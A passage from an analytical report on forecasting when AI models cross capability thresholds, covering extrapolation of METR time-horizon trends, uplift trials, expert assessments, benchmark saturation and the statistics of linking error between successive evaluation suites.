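Still, using this method to judge a half-year's group of models cost only $55–105, a tiny fraction of the cost of timing people on a new suite of long tasks. An evaluator with saved transcripts could run the method within days of a model's release, and a result far from the trend would be a good reason to speed up work on the successor.

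### Extending the old trend

Extrapolation needs only the last reliable measurement and a growth rate, but both are uncertain, and the error from the growth rate increases with time. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how much the starting point matters. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, though its true length would probably be around 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because recent growth might have been faster.

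METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, after seeing this estimate, Cotra guessed that AI time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. She also relied on results from the suite's 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, 14 of which Opus 4.6 had solved at least some of the time. She wrote that she no longer saw any solid trend that could rule out full automation of AI research soon.

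The table extends the trend by ten months from the bottom, middle and top of Opus 4.6's range, using three doubling times that METR has published for different suites and periods:

| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 hours | 32 hours | 178 hours |
| 4.3 months | 27 hours | 60 hours | 331 hours |
| 2.9 months | 58 hours | 131 hours | 720 hours |

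Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months, so Cotra's revision depended on either very fast growth or a starting point above METR's central estimate. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which is near the low end of the table, but that figure comes from different tasks.

An older measurement can be a better starting point than the newest one. If the errors are independent, the forecast's standard error in doublings is

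√(starting error² + (months ahead × error in monthly growth)²)

METR's ranges imply a starting error of about 0.93 doublings for Opus 4.6 and 0.54 for Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier. If the growth rate is uncertain by 0.06 doublings a month, a ten-month forecast from Opus 4.6 has an error of 1.11 doublings, while a 12.5-month forecast from Opus 4.5 to the same date has an error of 0.92. Forecasting from both models is better still, but the newer one should get less weight than its position at the end of the chart suggests.

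*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed the newer estimate of about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used a general capability index to predict 16 hours for the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, before METR had tested it. METR's result could not properly check that prediction. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so METR gave no precise estimates above that level.

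### Lower bounds from single feats

A model that completes one very difficult project shows that such a project is possible, even when no suite contains anything like it. In her March revision, Cotra cited AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, projects that would take people weeks or months. She concluded that agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on some extremely well-specified software tasks.

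For a forecast, a feat shows that a capability existed by a certain date, but not when it first appeared, how far beyond the feat the model could go, or how reliable the model is. One success in one attempt only establishes, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above 5%. If people tried 100 such projects and publicized the one that worked, the true rate could be about 1%. Reports may also leave out how much a person helped, and the chosen project may suit AI unusually well. A compiler, for example, has a detailed specification and plenty of existing tests.

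Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by choosing the project in advance, fixing the number of attempts and recording every failure. AISI did much of this for cyberattacks in its Zero Energy test. Low reliability is less reassuring for some dangers than for ordinary work. An attacker who can make 50 undetected attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

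The absence of feats is much weaker evidence. People may not have tried or published what they found, and developers' safeguards may block attempts that would reveal a dangerous capability.

### Trials with human participants

Many thresholds concern what a person could do with a model's help. To measure that directly, researchers recruit people with the relevant skill level and randomly choose half to use the model, while the rest use only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The difference in their results is called uplift. For Anthropic's threshold about people with basic technical training, uplift is more relevant than any score a model gets on its own.

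Such trials need many people. Suppose 20% of participants complete a laboratory task without the model and 40% complete it with the model. With 20 people in each group, the 95% interval extends about 28 percentage points on either side of the estimated difference, so the trial would often miss a doubling of the success rate. Researchers would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For safety, they also have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials, and volunteers may be less persistent than someone who intends harm.

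Trials are also slow. A recent biology trial took months, and developers may release a stronger model before such a trial ends. A positive result probably still applies to the stronger model if its safeguards are no stricter, but a negative result doesn't rule anything out for that model. Results can also be hard to repeat as AI use spreads. METR's first trial with software developers, in 2025, found no significant gain in productivity. METR later considered its method less reliable and began looking at surveys and observational data.

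Forecasters can extrapolate uplift much as they extrapolate scores. The AI Futures Project combines separate forecasts based on coding uplift, AI revenue and time horizons. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives uplift the most weight because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to automated coding. The group acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure and that revenue is a less direct sign of coding ability. Combining the forecasts reduces the effect of an error in any one measure, but doesn't remove an error common to all three.

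### Expert judgement with inside access

Experts can consider evidence that doesn't fit into a score, such as how a company's researchers use its models. The most thorough recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

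This expert judgement still depended partly on benchmarks, so it wasn't fully independent of the suites it was meant to replace. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

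A survey of a developer's own staff, like the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, is faster but easier to distrust. Even if all 16 respondents agreed, as many as 17% of their colleagues could hold a different view. Employees know the model's everyday weaknesses better than outsiders do, which is an advantage but may lead them to underestimate what it could do with a better scaffold.

### When a suite can no longer rule a capability out

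When a suite's scores can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, one response is to treat the threshold as crossed until better evidence arrives. The best argument for this is that a developer can remove unnecessary safeguards later, but may be unable to undo the harm from a model released without necessary ones. Developers also decide when to start work on a successor, and they benefit from leaving a suite saturated if saturation has no consequences. Requiring safeguards at saturation gives them a reason to build the successor early.

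The opposing view is that a saturated proxy is weak evidence of real harm. Failing simple biology questions suggests that a model can't help someone make a weapon, but passing them doesn't show that it can, because answering questions is only a small part of the work. METR notes that AI performance falls substantially when people grade the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Suites are also likely to saturate before models are equally good at real work because, as Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, and most suites consist of such tasks.

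On this view, a rule based on saturation would mostly measure how easy the old suite was. It would burden legitimate biologists and security researchers, and repeated false alarms could make people take thresholds less seriously. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) supports part of this case by arguing that AI has no scale on which equal steps always represent equal gains in capability. But without such a scale, a small rise in a score could also hide a very large gain.

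Much of the disagreement is about how often a model below the threshold would saturate the suite. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and assumes that any model that has crossed it would saturate the suite. A saturated result then raises the probability to only 18% if half of the models below the threshold would also saturate the suite, but to 69% if just one in 20 would.

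Whether to add safeguards then depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If wrongly leaving them out is 20 times as harmful as wrongly adding them, adding them is worthwhile when the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is above 1/21, or about 5%. Both results in the example exceed that threshold, so someone could accept that the suite is weak evidence and still favor safeguards. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%, and only the stronger evidence would justify safeguards.

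Developers have sometimes treated a capability threshold as crossed, and sometimes not, when they were unsure whether a model had crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not clearly rule out that the model needed these safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks with ChatGPT agent that July. By contrast, Anthropic did not treat a threshold as crossed after Opus 4.6's results on AI research or Mythos 5.1's results on the saturated influence test.

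Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led to a dispute over the same issue. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

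In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. A developer that waits for a review like this before adding safeguards could have a much more capable model by the time it gets the review.

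## How linking error changes a forecast crossing date

Calibrating a successor ends the blind interval, but the threshold and most of the trend may still be on the old suite's scale. The forecast then depends on the link to estimate how far the newest model is from the threshold and how fast models are approaching it. Linking error, the uncertainty that the link adds to every comparison across the changeover, can affect both estimates.

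### Moving the threshold to the common scale

If a threshold is stated as a score, the forecaster first has to convert it to an ability. If the old suite's tasks are equally hard and have a slope of 1, a score of 90% corresponds to an ability 2.2 logits above their difficulty. The forecaster then has to convert this threshold with the same formula used for the models. If the successor's tasks are four logits harder, the threshold is 1.8 logits below their difficulty, and a model at the threshold would solve about 14% of them.

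The 2.2-logit figure is wrong for many real suites. If 30 of 40 tasks have a difficulty of 0 and ten have a difficulty of 4, a model needs an ability of about 4.5 to average 90%, which is 3.5 logits above the average difficulty. Broken tasks also raise the threshold. If two of 40 equally hard tasks are impossible, scoring 36 means solving 36 of the 38 solvable ones, which takes an ability 2.9 logits above their difficulty. If ability grows by 2 logits a year, a forecaster who overlooked the broken tasks would put the crossing four months too early.

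A numerical threshold can still be ambiguous. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss points out that 80% success on month-long tasks could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to one picked at random. The second standard is stricter because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. If ability grows steadily, Moss's average forecast is February 2029 for the first standard and October 2030 for the second, a difference of 20 months. If growth speeds up, the dates are February 2028 and January 2029, a difference of 11 months.

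### Shift errors and scale errors

A threshold above the old suite's ceiling can't be expressed as a score on that suite. Suppose specialists instead compare a dangerous attack with the old tasks and rate its difficulty at 6.0 on the old scale. The developer sets its threshold at an ability of 6.0, which gives a model an even chance of succeeding at the attack. The newest model has run only on the successor, and its result converts to an ability of 4.0 on the old scale. If frontier ability grows by 2 logits a year, the forecast crossing is a year away.

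A shift error changes every ability converted from the successor by the same amount. If growth is 2 logits a year and the link makes the newest model look 0.5 logits too capable, the remaining distance appears to be 1.5 logits instead of 2, and the forecast crossing is nine months away instead of twelve. The same error moves the date further when growth is slower, by five and a half months at 1.1 logits a year.

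The shift doesn't change the distance between the model and the threshold if the forecaster converts them together. If the specialists had compared the attack with the successor's tasks instead, the faulty link would have moved the model to 4.5 and the threshold to 6.5, leaving them two logits apart.

A scale error stretches or shrinks distances. Suppose the anchors' average difficulty is 1.0 on the old scale, the model is at 4.0, three logits above them, and the link makes converted distances 10% too large. The model then appears to be at 4.3. If the growth rate is also estimated from the successor, it appears to be 2.2 logits a year, and the crossing looks nine months away.

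Converting both the model's score and the threshold removes this error only if the growth rate also comes from the successor. The distance and the rate are then both 10% too large, so the errors cancel. If the growth rate comes from the old suite, the crossing looks 10% further away than it is. Scale errors can be much larger than 10%. In the earlier example, the leaked anchor made the link's slope about 40% too high.

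### How a shift can look like an acceleration

A forecaster who fits one line through the results from both suites also gets the wrong growth rate. Suppose developers release models at even intervals over L years, the changeover falls in the middle, and a shift error d raises all the results after it. The error adds a step to the series. Least-squares fitting gives that step a slope equal to its covariance with time, dL/8, divided by the variance of time, L²/12:

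false growth = (dL/8) / (L²/12) = 1.5d/L

A linking error of d logits adds false growth of 6f(1 − f)d/L logits a year to a series L years long, where f is the fraction of the series completed before the changeover. An error of 0.5 logits halfway through a two-year series therefore adds 0.375 logits a year, which makes growth of 2 logits a year look 19% faster and growth of 1.1 look 34% faster. A changeover nine tenths of the way through has about a third of the effect of one in the middle. The formula assumes many models. With eight, the false growth in the two-year example is 0.33 logits a year.

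The fitted line also ends too high, placing the frontier at 4.6 instead of 4.0 in the example. Combined with the inflated growth rate, this makes the crossing appear seven months away instead of 12. A shift error of 0.5 logits in the other direction makes it appear 19 months away. Setting the threshold on the successor would correct the distance to the threshold but not the growth rate, so with the upward error the forecast would still be two and a half months early.

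To check for a false acceleration, the forecaster can fit each side of the changeover separately. If the error is a pure shift, both lines rise by 2 logits a year and are 0.5 logits apart at the changeover. The forecaster can also fit one growth rate to both sides while allowing a jump at the changeover. Allowing the jump removes the false growth, but it doubles the standard error of the growth rate when the changeover is in the middle of the data, because a jump and a steady rise fit much of the same data.

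Neither fit can show whether the jump is an error, because a new training method might have arrived at the same time as the successor. With separate fits, a scale error can also look like a change of pace, which is a risk in cases like METR's first changeover, where the estimated doubling time fell. Running some models on both suites helps with both problems. If, after conversion, the gap between an older and a newer model is larger on the successor than on the old suite, the scale is probably wrong.

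A forecaster can check whether the acceleration depends on a single anchor task or overlap model by refitting the link without each one in turn. If the acceleration disappears without one anchor, the forecaster should inspect that task before reporting that AI progress has sped up.

### Estimating the error from the anchors

The OECD publishes a linking error with the trends from PISA, its survey of 15-year-olds' reading, mathematics and science. *Scaling PISA Cognitive Data* (OECD, 2014) explains that the 2012 link was a pure shift, which gave the questions shared with 2009 the same average difficulty as before. Individual questions still became easier or harder relative to that average. A different selection of shared questions would have produced a slightly different shift, and the linking error estimates the size of that difference.

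For each of n anchors, let c be its new difficulty minus its old one after the shift, so that the values of c average zero. If the anchors are independent,

linking error = √( Σc² / (n(n − 1)) )

This is the standard deviation of the anchors' movements divided by the square root of the number of anchors. PISA questions come in units that share a text or a problem, however, and Monseur and Berezner showed in 2007 that treating them as independent was inadequate. PISA's formula from 2006 to 2012 therefore compares whole units:

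linking error = √( Σ m_j²(c_j − c̄)² / (K(K − 1)m̄²) )

Here K is the number of units, c_j is the average movement in unit j, c̄ is the average of the c_j values, m_j is the number of points unit j is worth, and m̄ is the average number of points per unit.

Suppose a cyber suite has eight anchors, two in each of four simulated networks. After the shift, their movements in logits are 1.2 and 0.6 in the first network, −1.0 and −0.8 in the second, 0.8 and 0.2 in the third, and −0.4 and −0.6 in the fourth. Treating the eight movements as independent gives a linking error of 0.29 logits, but grouping them by network gives 0.42, because tasks in the same network moved together. If progress is 2 logits a year, an error of 0.42 logits equals two and a half months.

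School surveys can keep this error small by using many anchors. According to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, the 2007 and 2011 rounds of TIMSS, another international survey, had 126 eighth-grade mathematics questions in common. If that many independent anchors moved as much as the eight in the example, the linking error would be 0.07 logits.

The formula misses any change that affects all the anchors equally, such as a better scaffold, because the shift absorbs it. The linking error it gives is therefore a minimum, and the evaluator has to look for common changes another way, such as with a bridge study. The anchors' movements also include chance errors in the two calibrations, so a forecaster who adds those errors separately would count them twice.

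The error is larger when the tasks' slopes drift as well. Robitzsch (2023), in *Linking Error in the 2PL Model*, derives a formula for this case. If slope and difficulty drift independently, it becomes

linking error = √( (s_b² + D²s_a²) / n )

where s_b is the standard deviation of the drift in difficulty, s_a is that of the drift in the logarithm of the slope, and D is the distance between the test-takers' average ability and the anchors' average difficulty. In a school survey, D is usually small. For new models three logits above eight independent anchors, an s_a of 0.25 would raise the linking error from 0.29 to 0.39 logits.

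Leaving out one anchor at a time can also give a numerical error, by a method called the jackknife:

linking error = √( ((n − 1)/n) × Σ(x_i − x)² )

Here x is the result with all the anchors and x_i is the result without anchor i. A forecaster can use the crossing date as x, which gives the error in months. If anchors share a network, the forecaster should leave out whole networks rather than single anchors. In simulations with 10 to 80 test questions, Robitzsch found that the jackknife performed about as well as the best version of the direct formula.

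Since 2015, PISA has estimated linking error by recalculating countries' earlier averages with the new scaling and measuring how far they move from the published ones (OECD, *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles*, 2019). *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024) argues that this method captures different kinds of uncertainty from the older formula rather than generalizing it. An AI evaluator who changes both the anchors and the statistical model should therefore check the effect of each.

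### Adding the error to a forecast

To calculate the standard error of a change between two rounds, the OECD squares each round's standard error and the linking error, adds them and takes the square root. Norway's average in mathematics was 495 in 2003 and 498 in 2009, with standard errors of 2.38 and 2.40. The linking error of 1.99 raises the standard error of the change from 3.4 to 3.9 points. Testing more pupils would reduce the standard errors of the two averages but not the linking error, which affects every pupil's score equally. Similarly, running more new models on a successor doesn't reduce the error in an existing link.

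In the AI example, suppose the newest model's ability estimate has a standard error of 0.3 logits before linking. Adding a linking error of 0.42 logits raises it to √(0.3² + 0.42²) = 0.52. If ability grows by 2 logits a year, a rough 95% interval for the crossing date widens from ±3.5 months to ±6 months.

This calculation treats the growth rate as known, which is wrong if the forecaster has fitted one line through both suites. A simulation can account for the effect on the growth rate:

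1. Draw a random shift from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the linking error.
2. Add the same shift to every result from the successor.
3. Refit the trend and record the new crossing date.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the dates.

The forecaster can draw errors in the models' abilities and errors in the scale in the same simulation. PISA uses a similar method for estimates with no simple formula. For trends up to 2018, the OECD drew 2,000 sets of linking errors with the true trend set to zero, so any trend in the simulated results came only from the linking errors.

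In the two-year example, a linking error of 0.42 logits gives a 95% range of about 4 to 26 months for a crossing that is really 12 months away. If the forecaster allows a jump at the changeover and measures the distance from the successor's results, the linking error alone gives a range of 7 to 17 months. The growth rate is less certain with this method, which would widen the range.

### Errors over several changeovers

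Three changeovers with independent linking errors of 0.42 logits each give a total error of √3 × 0.42 = 0.73 logits, or more than four months of progress at 2 logits a year. Biases accumulate faster than independent errors. If the evaluator always chooses the hardest-looking tasks as anchors, and each link therefore overstates the new models' ability by 0.3 logits, three links overstate it by 0.9 logits. Scale errors multiply, so three links that each stretch distances by 10% stretch them by 33% in total.

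Only the links between the suite on which the threshold was set and the suite used to test the newest model affect the estimated distance to the threshold. A developer can therefore reduce the linking error in that distance by resetting the threshold on the latest successor suite, for example by having specialists compare the dangerous attack with that suite's tasks. Estimates of long-run growth rates would still depend on the earlier links.

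Linking error especially affects comparisons of growth in different periods. Suppose an evaluator uses three suites in turn, one year apart, with a linking error of 0.42 logits at each changeover. The difference between the two years' growth then has a standard error of √2 × 0.42 = 0.59 logits. An apparent rise from 2 to 3 logits a year would be only 1.7 standard errors, too few to rule out chance even if the evaluator measured the models perfectly. The OECD gives a similar example from Greece, where mathematics scores rose by 14 points from 2003 to 2006 and by 7 from 2006 to 2009. The apparent slowdown of 7 points had a standard error of 8.3, so it was not statistically significant.

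### Detecting a doubling of the pace

In their simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months. They generated models whose capabilities grew steadily and then suddenly faster, along with 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped scores near 0% or 100%. They estimated capabilities from the remaining scores and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, estimating the date of the bend as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

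That result assumes moderate noise and an acceleration in every model. Raising the noise from half the standard level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. In simulations without acceleration, the false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

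The simulated results came from many overlapping benchmarks, so the series never depended on a single link, but a saturated suite and its successor may have only one. If growth doubles from 1.1 to 2.2 logits a year, the extra progress in the first three months is 0.28 logits, less than a linking error of 0.42. If the doubling coincided with the changeover, the extra progress would take about nine months to reach twice the linking error. This would take less time if the successor already had a trend from before the acceleration, because a comparison within one suite needs no link.

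On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the 2 the researchers required. Kwa and colleagues had found a similar change in 2024 within METR's first suite, where the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four. Because that result came from a single suite, a changeover could not have caused it, so linking error is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

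Ho and colleagues also refitted their scale 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The average growth rate over the whole period was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the refits. This supports the long-run rate, but it doesn't test whether the bend would still appear without some of the benchmarks.

### When several trends fit equally well

A forecaster also has to decide what shape the trend will take. The four models that Moss found to fit METR's version 1.1 results about equally well differ in this shape: one assumes steady growth in ability, two allow growth to accelerate, and one levels off. These are the average forecasts for when models will have a 50% chance of completing tasks of a given length:

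| Shape of the trend | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The dates forecast using the first three shapes differ by ten months for one-month tasks and by more than two and a half years for 125-year tasks. Moss warns that the forecasts' ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact. METR makes the related point that forecasts from the AI Futures Project's timelines model are very sensitive to how quickly growth accelerates, and there is little data on that.

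A longer history might help distinguish the four shapes. In a reply to Moss, a METR researcher noted that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that steady growth or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. But using the older results means joining versions 1.0 and 1.1. When Moss joined them, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, and the combined series had a visible kink near the start of the version 1.1 data. The kink was already well known, so it may be real, but an error in the join could exaggerate it or hide part of it.

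A shift error can also create false curvature. In a two-year series with steady growth, an upward error of 0.5 logits three quarters of the way through makes the best-fitting quadratic curve accelerate, with its growth rate rising by 0.7 logits per year each year. The same error exactly halfway through makes the fit steeper but adds no curvature. A forecaster comparing curve shapes should therefore repeat the comparison for each simulated shift, or allow a jump at the changeover in every fit.

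For Moss's one-month forecast, the choice of trend shape matters more than a moderate shift in the horizons. With steady growth and a doubling time of 4.3 months, a link that made current horizons half a doubling too long would move the date by about two months. If the same error also led the forecaster to choose the quadratic trend over the steady one, the date would move by another ten months.
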